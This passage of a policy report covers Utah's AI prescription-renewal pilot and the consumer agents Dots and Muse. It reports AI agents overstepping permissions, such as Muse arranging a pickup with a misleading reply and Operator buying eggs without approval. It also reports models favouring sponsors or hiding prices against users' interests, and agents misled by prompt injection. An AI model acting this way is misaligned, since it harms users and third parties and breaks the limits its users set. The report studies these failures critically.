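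The point about physician review is a good answer to the demand for immediate suspension, but a weaker one to the board's underlying objection about what will happen once physicians no longer review renewals in advance. The state had also missed an easy chance to avoid the dispute. Doctronic's proposal, which is part of the agreement, described the pilot as an opportunity for the medical board to learn and promised to share the results with it.

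Oversight has improved since then. The board and the office have set up a joint working group. Stanford Law School's *Utah's Experiment With AI-Driven Prescription Renewals* (2026) summarises a March commentary by Mello that criticised the lack of plans for an independent evaluation or for publishing Doctronic's results. The state has since published the five-month data and started an independent review, but no results from the review appear to be public.

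Mello also pointed out that doctors use expiring prescriptions to bring patients in for check-ups, which can reveal unrelated problems. Doctronic preserves some of these appointments by limiting how many times each drug can be renewed without a visit.

In June, the American College of Physicians (2026), which represents specialists in internal medicine, urged the board to oppose any move to autonomous renewals without independently validated evidence. It argued that agreement rates alone can't establish safety. Researchers should also find out whether the system misses important medical problems, wrongly approves or refuses renewals, or works less well for some groups of patients.

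### The memorandum on health records

The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy (2026) considered the problem of missing information in a memorandum on May 6. Surescripts shows which prescriptions a patient has filled. A full medical record may also contain laboratory results, blood-pressure readings, a diagnosis the patient doesn't mention, or a note that a hospital has stopped the drug. The office compared three options:

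- Doctronic could renew a prescription only if it obtained the patient's record or the patient agreed to a free video appointment;
- Doctronic would have to recommend one of these, but patients could decline both and give a reason;
- Doctronic could continue as before.

The office recommended the second option. It cited an estimate that 22% of Utah adults have no primary care provider, so a strict requirement might exclude the people the service could help most. It also argued that other renewals often happen without a full record. Utah pharmacists, for example, can give an emergency refill of many drugs using only the pharmacy's own records.

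The memorandum openly states the limits of that comparison. A pharmacist may know the patient and can talk to them face to face. Drug Topics (2026) notes that a pharmacist can also measure a patient's blood pressure before renewing lisinopril, which Doctronic's system can't do. The office acknowledged that a patient's history matters most in treating chronic disease, which is what the pilot covers.

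Two of the office's arguments for the weaker requirement are unconvincing. One is that physicians review every renewal in phase 1, but the pilot is meant to test whether that review can end. The other is that the drug list already excludes medicines that need routine laboratory monitoring. Yet the memorandum describes kidney tests as relevant to metformin and liver tests as relevant to statins, and both medicines are on the list. It also proposes that patients on certain blood thinners have current laboratory results on file before each renewal.

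The proposed safeguards for individual drugs are more persuasive, because they address specific ways a renewal could go wrong. Before renewing apixaban, rivaroxaban or clopidogrel, the system would have to ask about bleeding, stroke symptoms, new painkillers and planned operations. Any "yes" would send the case to a physician. These patients would also see a physician after about 90 days and then twice a year. The office proposed similar visits for people taking the steroid prednisone long term, and a blood test for those taking the diuretic chlorthalidone.

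The office also objected to Doctronic's terms of service, which stated that the company "cannot be held liable for medical malpractice" and capped damages at $200 or six months of fees, whichever was greater. It wanted the company to delete the first clause and stop applying the cap to the pilot's renewals. The state's slides for the board list clearer liability terms and better access to records among the improvements to the pilot. But the only contract changes the FAQ lists are the new rule for phase 2 and the removal of two drugs, so it is unclear how much of the memorandum is binding.

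### The FDA and the pilot's expansion

A state can suspend its own laws but not federal ones, such as the FDA's rules on medical devices. Researchers at Penn LDI, a health policy institute at the University of Pennsylvania, conclude from FDA guidance that Doctronic's system is a medical device. The company considers the system part of the practice of medicine, which states regulate. Its executives wouldn't tell The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) whether they had asked the FDA for permission.

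The FDA has signalled that it doesn't plan to intervene, according to the Associated Press' *Is AI ready to refill prescriptions?* (2026). But it hasn't authorised the system, which would have involved examining evidence of safety. In practice, Utah is the only regulator checking whether the system works. The agreement makes Doctronic responsible for obtaining any federal permission it needs, so the company would bear the risk if the FDA changed its mind.

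Utah has meanwhile approved more pilots. Bruce (2026) reports in *Utah's AI physician experiment expands* that the programme now includes Legion, Nolla and August AI, and that two large health systems, Intermountain and University of Utah Health, have signed on. Legion and August AI renew existing prescriptions, as Doctronic does. Nolla's system diagnoses mild acne and chooses a cream or gel for it, and is subject to the stricter rules on physician agreement. In its slides, the state asked the medical board for help with about 40 more proposals.

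## Personal agents that shop, write and spend for their users

Utah's prescription agent works from a fixed list of drugs, and for now a physician checks every renewal. OpenAI's Dots and Meta's Muse can work in any account a user connects, and usually only the user checks what they do. Both companies say users approve purchases, but neither appears to have published how often its agent makes mistakes in ordinary use. In experiments, similar agents often failed when repeating tasks they had already completed, and sellers and sponsors can influence what such agents choose.

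### What Dots and Muse may do

Meta launched its personal AI agent, Muse, in the US in September 2026 for people aged 18 and over. Muse can send email, book travel, fill out forms and negotiate (Ortutay, 2026, *Meta launches personal AI agent, Muse, emphasizes safety and privacy*). It runs on its own computer in Meta's cloud and keeps working after the user closes the app. Meta (2026) states that a separate system called Sentinel must approve anything Muse does before it reaches the internet. Sentinel can allow an action, block it or ask the user (Axios, 2026, *Meta debuts Muse, its long-planned personal AI agent*).

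OpenAI launched Dots later the same month and opened them to Plus subscribers on December 2. A Dot also has its own computer and works in the apps its user connects. OpenAI's *Bringing dots to more people in ChatGPT* gives the example of a Dot that notices a price cut on a television its user bought a few weeks earlier. The Dot checks the shop's price-match policy and starts a refund request once the user approves.

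| | Dots | Muse |
|---|---|---|
| **Purchases** | In ChatGPT Wallet, the user reviews the items and total, picks a card and confirms with a security check such as a fingerprint | In the UK, the user approves each purchase separately, even with a saved payment method |
| **Other actions** | The user sets rules for what the Dot may do alone, and a separate check runs before it acts | Tasks the user has already authorised can go ahead if they are low-risk; Sentinel refers more sensitive ones to the user |
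| **Supervision** | The user can review the work and pause the Dot | The user can read a log of actions, take over the browser or stop the task |

These rules may loosen. ChatGPT Wallet opened in November to US subscribers on the more expensive Pro plan, and Steele's *OpenAI rolls out ChatGPT Wallet to let Dots AI agents make purchases* (2026) reports that OpenAI expects users to delegate more over time. The rules on purchases also don't cover many other important actions. GeekRadar's *Meta launches Muse in the UK* (2026) notes that a user can let Muse read email without letting it send any, but someone who grants both permissions may not see each message before Muse sends it.

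EconoTimes' *Meta's Muse Arranged a Pickup After Seller Allowed Marketplace Replies* (2026) relays the account of Matt Robb, who was selling a keyboard in Toronto. He had turned on a setting that let Muse reply to messages on Facebook Marketplace, and he expected it to ask again before anyone visited. Muse arranged a pickup while he was out, in a reply that suggested he was home. The buyer waited about 20 minutes and left with nothing. Robb had given permission to send messages, but this message committed him to a meeting, a difference that an agent can miss if it sorts its permissions by type of action.

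### What the makers have published about errors

Meta openly acknowledges in *How We Built Safety Into Muse* (Sheasha, 2026) that Muse "can and will still make mistakes". It expects its safety systems to make them much rarer and less damaging, though this is a prediction rather than a measured result. Pogorelec (2026), in *Meta outlines Muse Wonder safeguards for AI agents acting on your behalf*, reports that Meta also acknowledges that its later Muse Wonder models make errors in multi-step reasoning, and that it recommends having a person confirm anything irreversible.

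Both companies describe their security in more detail than their accuracy. Meta offers up to $130,000 for a prompt injection that affects one user. A prompt injection is text planted in an email or web page that an agent mistakes for an instruction. The reward can help uncover ways to attack Muse, but not how often Muse makes mistakes when nobody is attacking it, such as ordering the wrong shoe size. OpenAI's *How we build safety, security, and privacy into dots* (2026) likewise describes secure workspaces, sign-ins and checks.

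Individual reports of errors can't show how often agents fail, because nobody knows how many tasks went well. 404 Media's *Meta Director of AI Safety* describes how the director of alignment at Meta's AI lab had to rush to stop an AI agent from deleting her inbox. Even an expert can make what she called a "rookie mistake" in setting up an agent.

### Reliability over repeated tasks

An agent that orders the groceries has to get them right every week. Yao, Shinn and colleagues (2024) introduced a measure of this called pass^k in *τ-bench*, a test in which agents serve the simulated customers of a shop and an airline. Pass^k is the chance that an agent succeeds on all *k* independent tries at a task, averaged over the tasks in the test. If the chance of success on task *i* is *p*ᵢ and there are *m* tasks, then

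pass^k = (*p*₁^k + *p*₂^k + … + *p*ₘ^k) / *m*

Suppose one agent, Even, has a 90% chance of success on every task, while another, Patchy, always succeeds on 90% of tasks and always fails on the other 10%.

| | Even | Patchy |
|---|---|---|
| **Succeeds on one try** | 90% | 90% |
| **Succeeds on both of 2 tries** | 81% | 90% |
| **Succeeds on all 4 tries** | 66% | 90% |
| **Succeeds on all 8 tries (pass^8)** | 43% | 90% |
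| **Succeeds on at least 1 of 8 tries** | over 99.99% | 90% |

An agent with an average success rate of 90% can have a pass^8 anywhere from 43%, like Even, to 90%, like Patchy.

The last row shows pass@k, a different measure that researchers often use for programming. It makes Even look better than Patchy. A programmer can run an agent eight times, test each result and keep one that works, but someone whose agent buys eight flights can't simply discard the seven they don't want.

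A higher pass^k doesn't always make an agent more useful. If a user asks Patchy for something it can't do, trying again won't help, and the user may not know in advance which tasks Patchy can't do. Even's mistakes might be easier to live with if the user notices them and can undo them easily. Patchy is better for a standing weekly order that has worked once, because the order will keep working as long as the shop's website and the agent stay the same.

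Pass^k is also easy to overestimate from a few tries. Yao and colleagues avoid this by calculating the share of possible sets of *k* tries that contain no failures. If an agent succeeds on 9 of 10 tries, only 9 of the 45 possible sets of eight avoid the failure, so pass^8 is estimated at 20%. Calculating 0.9^8 instead gives 43%, and that method overestimates on average. Yao and colleagues' method is right on average, but it needs at least *k* tries at each task, which makes testing expensive.

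In their test, GPT-4o, a 2024 model, completed fewer than half of the tasks on average, and its pass^8 on the shop tasks was below 25%. Newer models do far better on a single try, but Rabanser and colleagues found that consistency has improved less.

In the robustness tests, agents coped fairly well when a tool broke or returned an error, but reworded instructions with the same meaning still caused failures. A user who gets the right groceries from "the usual, but no milk" might not get them from "same as last week minus milk".

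To assess predictability, Rabanser and colleagues checked whether an agent's stated confidence matched its success rate and whether its confidence was higher when it succeeded than when it failed. An agent that reports 90% confidence in every order and gets 90% of them right passes the first check, but its confidence doesn't help the user decide which orders to inspect. Newer models did better on the first check. The researchers keep safety out of their overall reliability score because a good average could hide a rare but severe failure.

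These tests can't supply the missing error rates for Dots and Muse, because both products add checks that a model on its own lacks. Their makers could run the same tests on the finished products and publish pass^8 for common jobs such as reordering groceries or moving an appointment.

### Shopping agents that sellers can sway

An agent can complete every purchase correctly and still choose badly. For *What Is Your AI Agent Buying?*, Allouah, Besbes and colleagues (2025) built a mock shopping site and asked AI agents to buy everyday products from it. They randomly varied each product's position on the page, price, rating, number of reviews and labels. Because the positions were random, an agent that ignored position would have chosen products from each one equally often.

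The agents favoured products in the top row, though different models preferred different columns. They were less likely to choose a product labelled as sponsored and more likely to choose one that the site endorsed. They mostly preferred lower prices and better ratings, as a sensible shopper would, but the strength of these preferences varied sharply between models. Two people who gave identical instructions to different agents could therefore end up with different products.

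Sellers can exploit such habits. When the researchers had another AI rewrite a product's description to appeal to the agents, some products gained a substantial share of sales. People also respond to position and packaging, so the experiment doesn't show that agents shop worse than humans. But millions of users may share one agent, so a trick that works on it would affect all of them, whereas human shoppers are fooled by different things.

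In Microsoft's *Magentic Marketplace* (2025), Bansal, Hua and colleagues simulated a market in which 100 customers and 300 businesses each had an AI agent, and the agents dealt with each other. The customers wanted restaurant meals or home repairs, and the businesses competed to serve them. The customers' agents could search, ask questions, compare offers and pay.

Every model tended to accept the first offer it received, which gave a fast reply a 10- to 30-fold advantage over a better offer. If real agents behave this way, a plumber who takes ten minutes to work out an honest price will lose to one who replies instantly. When searches returned more businesses, agents still contacted only a few, and their customers generally ended up worse off.

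The researchers also had some businesses cheat, for example with fake awards or prompt injections. Claude Sonnet 4 resisted all of these tactics, while GPT-4o and two smaller models sent every payment to the cheating business under the strongest prompt injections. Developers have since replaced these models, and all the customers and businesses were invented, so the effects may differ in size for Dots or Muse. Still, the differences between models are a reason to test each product separately.

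### Conflicts of interest

The agents in those experiments had no reason to favour a seller, but the company behind a real agent might have a reason to, like the developer of the holiday assistant that favoured airlines which paid.

Muse has a free tier, and Meta makes most of its money from advertising. Meta says that Muse has no advertisements and that conversations are kept out of its advertising systems. Constantin (2026), in *Meta launches Muse, a personal AI agent*, calls this "a policy rather than a property of the system", at least until Meta releases a promised version whose contents the company can't see. Users have to trust Meta to keep to the policy. The private version would limit who can read the data, but it wouldn't settle how Muse chooses between two shops. Meta's UK partners include Currys and easyJet, but the list of partners doesn't show whether Muse favours them.

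*Ads in AI Chatbots?* (2026), by Addison Wu, Ryan Liu and others, tested what models do when their operator's interests conflict with the user's. The researchers gave models instructions that favoured a sponsor and then had simulated users ask for help, for example with booking a flight. Most models put the company ahead of the user in at least some situations:

- Grok 4.1 Fast recommended a sponsored option that cost almost twice as much in 83% of cases;
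- GPT-5.1 brought up a sponsored option when the user had already chosen something else in 94%;
- Qwen 3 Next hid prices that made the sponsor look bad in 24%.

The models' behaviour also depended on how rich or poor the user seemed. These figures show that an operator could make many models act against their users' interests by adding a few lines of instructions that the users never see. They don't show that any company gives its agent such instructions, and they aren't a ranking, because they describe particular models in particular situations.

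Conflicts of interest are even harder to notice in financial advice. Suppose an agent puts £20,000 of someone's savings in a fund that charges 1% a year instead of a similar one that charges 0.2%. If both grow by 5% a year before charges, the saver will have about £7,300 less after 20 years. The saver could easily miss this loss, because the savings will still have more than doubled.

People are poor judges of such advice even when the adviser has no conflict of interest. In *Are Generative AI Agents Effective Personalized Financial Advisors?* (2025), Takayanagi and colleagues had 64 people discuss investments with AI advisers. Participants were more satisfied with an adviser that had an extroverted personality, although it gave them worse advice. The Google DeepMind experiments on manipulation came closer to a real conflict of interest, because the AI had a hidden goal. It influenced people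 more on investments than on health or politics. The choices in those experiments were hypothetical or involved small sums, so they can't show how people would invest their own savings.

Disclosing a conflict of interest, the usual remedy, can backfire. In *The Dirt on Coming Clean*, Cain, Loewenstein and Moore (2005) asked people to estimate the value of coins in a jar with help from an adviser who had a better view. Advisers who earned more for accurate estimates suggested $16.48 on average. Those who earned more when the estimate was too high suggested $20.16 if they did not have to disclose this and $24.16 if they did. The estimators discounted the disclosed advice, but not by enough, and their guesses were further from the truth than without disclosure. An AI adviser may not exaggerate in response to disclosure as the human advisers did, but its users would still have to guess how much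 to discount its advice.

### A duty of loyalty for AI agents

Some legal scholars and computer scientists propose that AI agents, or the companies behind them, should owe users fiduciary duties like those of a doctor, lawyer or trustee. These include a duty of loyalty and a duty of care, which means serving the client competently. A lawyer can't represent both sides of a dispute, even if both would pay. A trustee who buys property from the trust may have to return it even if the price was fair, because courts don't want to examine every such deal for bias.

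A shopping agent under a duty of loyalty couldn't let a commission affect its choice. It also couldn't tell a seller the highest price its user would pay, or use what it learned from her email to sell her something. The duty would have to fall on a company, since software can't pay damages. US financial regulators already take this approach with automated investment advisers. Firms registered as investment advisers owe their clients fiduciary duties, whether a person or a program gives the advice.

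*Designing Fiduciary Artificial Intelligence* (Benthall and Shekman, 2023) sets out steps for building and auditing AI systems that act in the interests of the people they serve. Designers first establish the setting the system will work in and whom it serves, then find out what those people's interests are and how to combine them when they differ. They must do this before an auditor can check whether the system pursues those interests loyally and competently.

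An auditor could test an agent's loyalty by giving it pairs of identical requests and changing only who pays the developer. A loyal agent would pick a given hotel chain about equally often whether or not the chain pays a commission. Suppose an agent makes 1,000 bookings under each condition, and picks the chain 220 times without a commission and 340 times with one. The commission changed at least 120 bookings. If each of those rooms costs £30 more and is no better, users lose £3,600 for every 1,000 bookings.

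Auditors can also pose as customers. For *The Market for Financial Advice*, Mullainathan, Noeth and Schoar (2012) sent trained people to human advisers in and around Boston. Some of these clients presented portfolios that already suited them well, but the advisers often steered even them towards funds with higher fees. Auditing an AI agent this way would be much cheaper, because an auditor can repeat the same request thousands of times.

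Both kinds of test can miss a commission that shaped the agent's training, because an auditor can only switch off one that appears in the agent's instructions. If a developer had rewarded the model for bookings with the developer's partners, the agent would favour those partners in both halves of every pair. To detect this, auditors would need to see the developer's contracts and training records, or compare the agent's choices with those of independent experts.

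In *A Skeptical View of Information Fiduciaries*, Khan and Pozen (2019) raise a more basic objection to a similar proposal for social media companies. A company's directors already owe duties to the company and its shareholders. If the company earns its money by advertising to users, a serious duty of loyalty to them would conflict with its business, and a weak one would make it look respectable without changing much. Doctors and investment advisers also work for profit-seeking businesses, so the conflict doesn't always rule out such a duty. But patients and investors mostly pay for the service, directly or through insurance, so the objection is strongest for agents that are free to use.

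It is also unclear what loyalty requires of an agent with such a broad role. A lawyer handling a house sale doesn't have to decide whether the client should move, but a Dot looks for ways to help before its user asks. Its maker therefore has to decide whether loyalty means warning users about their spending or buying what they want without comment. A strict duty of loyalty might make companies so afraid of lawsuits that they build agents that nag users or refuse tasks they could do well.

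Agents can also harm people other than their users. Muse's reply about the keyboard misled the buyer, and an agent that served only its user might mislead others whenever doing so helped that user. Lawyers may not lie for their clients, so a duty of loyalty for agents would need similar limits.

A narrower rule could ban agents from taking payment from the sellers they choose between. It would be easier to enforce than a general duty, but it would not stop a company's agent from favouring the company's own products.

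### Approval, spending limits and reversal

Loyalty rules wouldn't prevent honest mistakes. Approval prompts can prevent them only if the user reads the prompt and knows what to look for. GeekRadar points out that if an agent orders the wrong shoe size at the right price, the total still looks plausible.

People often approve things without reading them. In *The Biggest Lie on the Internet*, Obar and Oeldorf-Hirsch invited 543 students to join a fake social network. Its terms required them to hand over their first-born child as payment, and 98% missed this. In *Android Permissions*, Felt and colleagues (2012) found that only 17% of people paid attention to the permissions an app requested when they installed it. People probably read a purchase request more carefully, because it is shorter than a contract and approving it costs money at once.

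The design of a prompt also matters. In *Alice in Warningland*, Akhawe and Felt (2013) analysed more than 25 million browser warnings. Chrome users ignored about 70% of warnings about insecure connections but fewer than a quarter of those about malware and phishing. This is evidence that people do not ignore every warning, though false alarms about connections were common and many users may have been right to continue.

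The nearest evidence on AI agents comes from programmers. *Claude Code auto mode* (Anthropic, 2026) reports that users of Anthropic's coding agent approved 93% of permission prompts. They could have approved that many whether or not they read them. Suppose a shopping agent proposes 1,000 purchases, 20 of them wrong, and its user rejects 70. A careful user might reject all 20 mistakes and 50 purchases she has changed her mind about. Someone who rejected 70 at random would catch only one or two mistakes. To tell these users apart, a company could insert harmless mistakes, such as a wrong size it would correct before ordering, and record which users notice.

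Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) found that new users let the coding agent act without step-by-step approval in about 20% of sessions, and experienced users in more than 40%. But experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, so they may have been watching it work instead of approving each step. People can't watch a shopping agent this way if it runs while they sleep.

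Meta's executives told Axios that they were aware users might approve requests by reflex, which is why Muse asks only about more sensitive actions. But a system then has to decide which actions are sensitive, and it can be wrong. In February 2025, Geoffrey Fowler of the *Washington Post* asked Operator, an earlier OpenAI agent, to find cheap eggs. It bought a dozen for $31.43, including delivery and other charges, without asking him, although OpenAI had designed it to seek approval before a purchase. Sentinel and the wallets reduce this danger by taking the decision away from the shopping agent, but automated checks also make mistakes. Anthropic's check for its coding agent missed 17% of a small set of real actions that had gone beyond what users wanted.

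Spending limits work even when nobody is watching the agent. Fortune (2026) reports that a wallet called PayBox lets users restrict an agent to purchases under $100. Visa told Schisgall that AI purchases on its network would be subject to spending limits and required approvals (*Visa to Secure Payments for Shoppers on ChatGPT in OpenAI Partnership*). A limit on each purchase still allows ten mistaken purchases of $99 each, so users also need a limit on the total. Muse can pay with a virtual card that works only for the approved purchase, which stops a shop from charging more but not from sending the wrong item.

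Being able to undo an agent's action helps after a mistake, if the user notices in time. Suppose 2% of an agent's orders are wrong, and each wrong order wastes £60 unless the user returns it, which costs £5. The user catches half of the wrong orders at an approval prompt and notices 80% of those that are delivered.

| Safeguard | Average loss per order |
|---|---|
| **None** | £1.20 |
| **Approval prompt only** | £0.60 |
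| **Returns only** | £0.32 |
| **Approval prompt and returns** | £0.16 |

Returns work better than prompts here because users can spot the wrong shoes more easily when trying them on than when reading a list. Prompts would work better if returns cost £40 or the user seldom opened the parcels. A £100 spending limit would not prevent these £60 mistakes, but it would help if the agent occasionally tried to buy a £900 sofa.

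Many of the things a personal agent does cannot be undone. A shop can refund a pair of shoes, but the user cannot take back an angry message once a sister has read it, or a home address once a stranger has seen it. An agent could wait briefly before sending a message so that the user can cancel it, as some email services already do. For messages that matter, a safer default is for the agent to act only as an adviser, writing a draft and leaving the user to send it.
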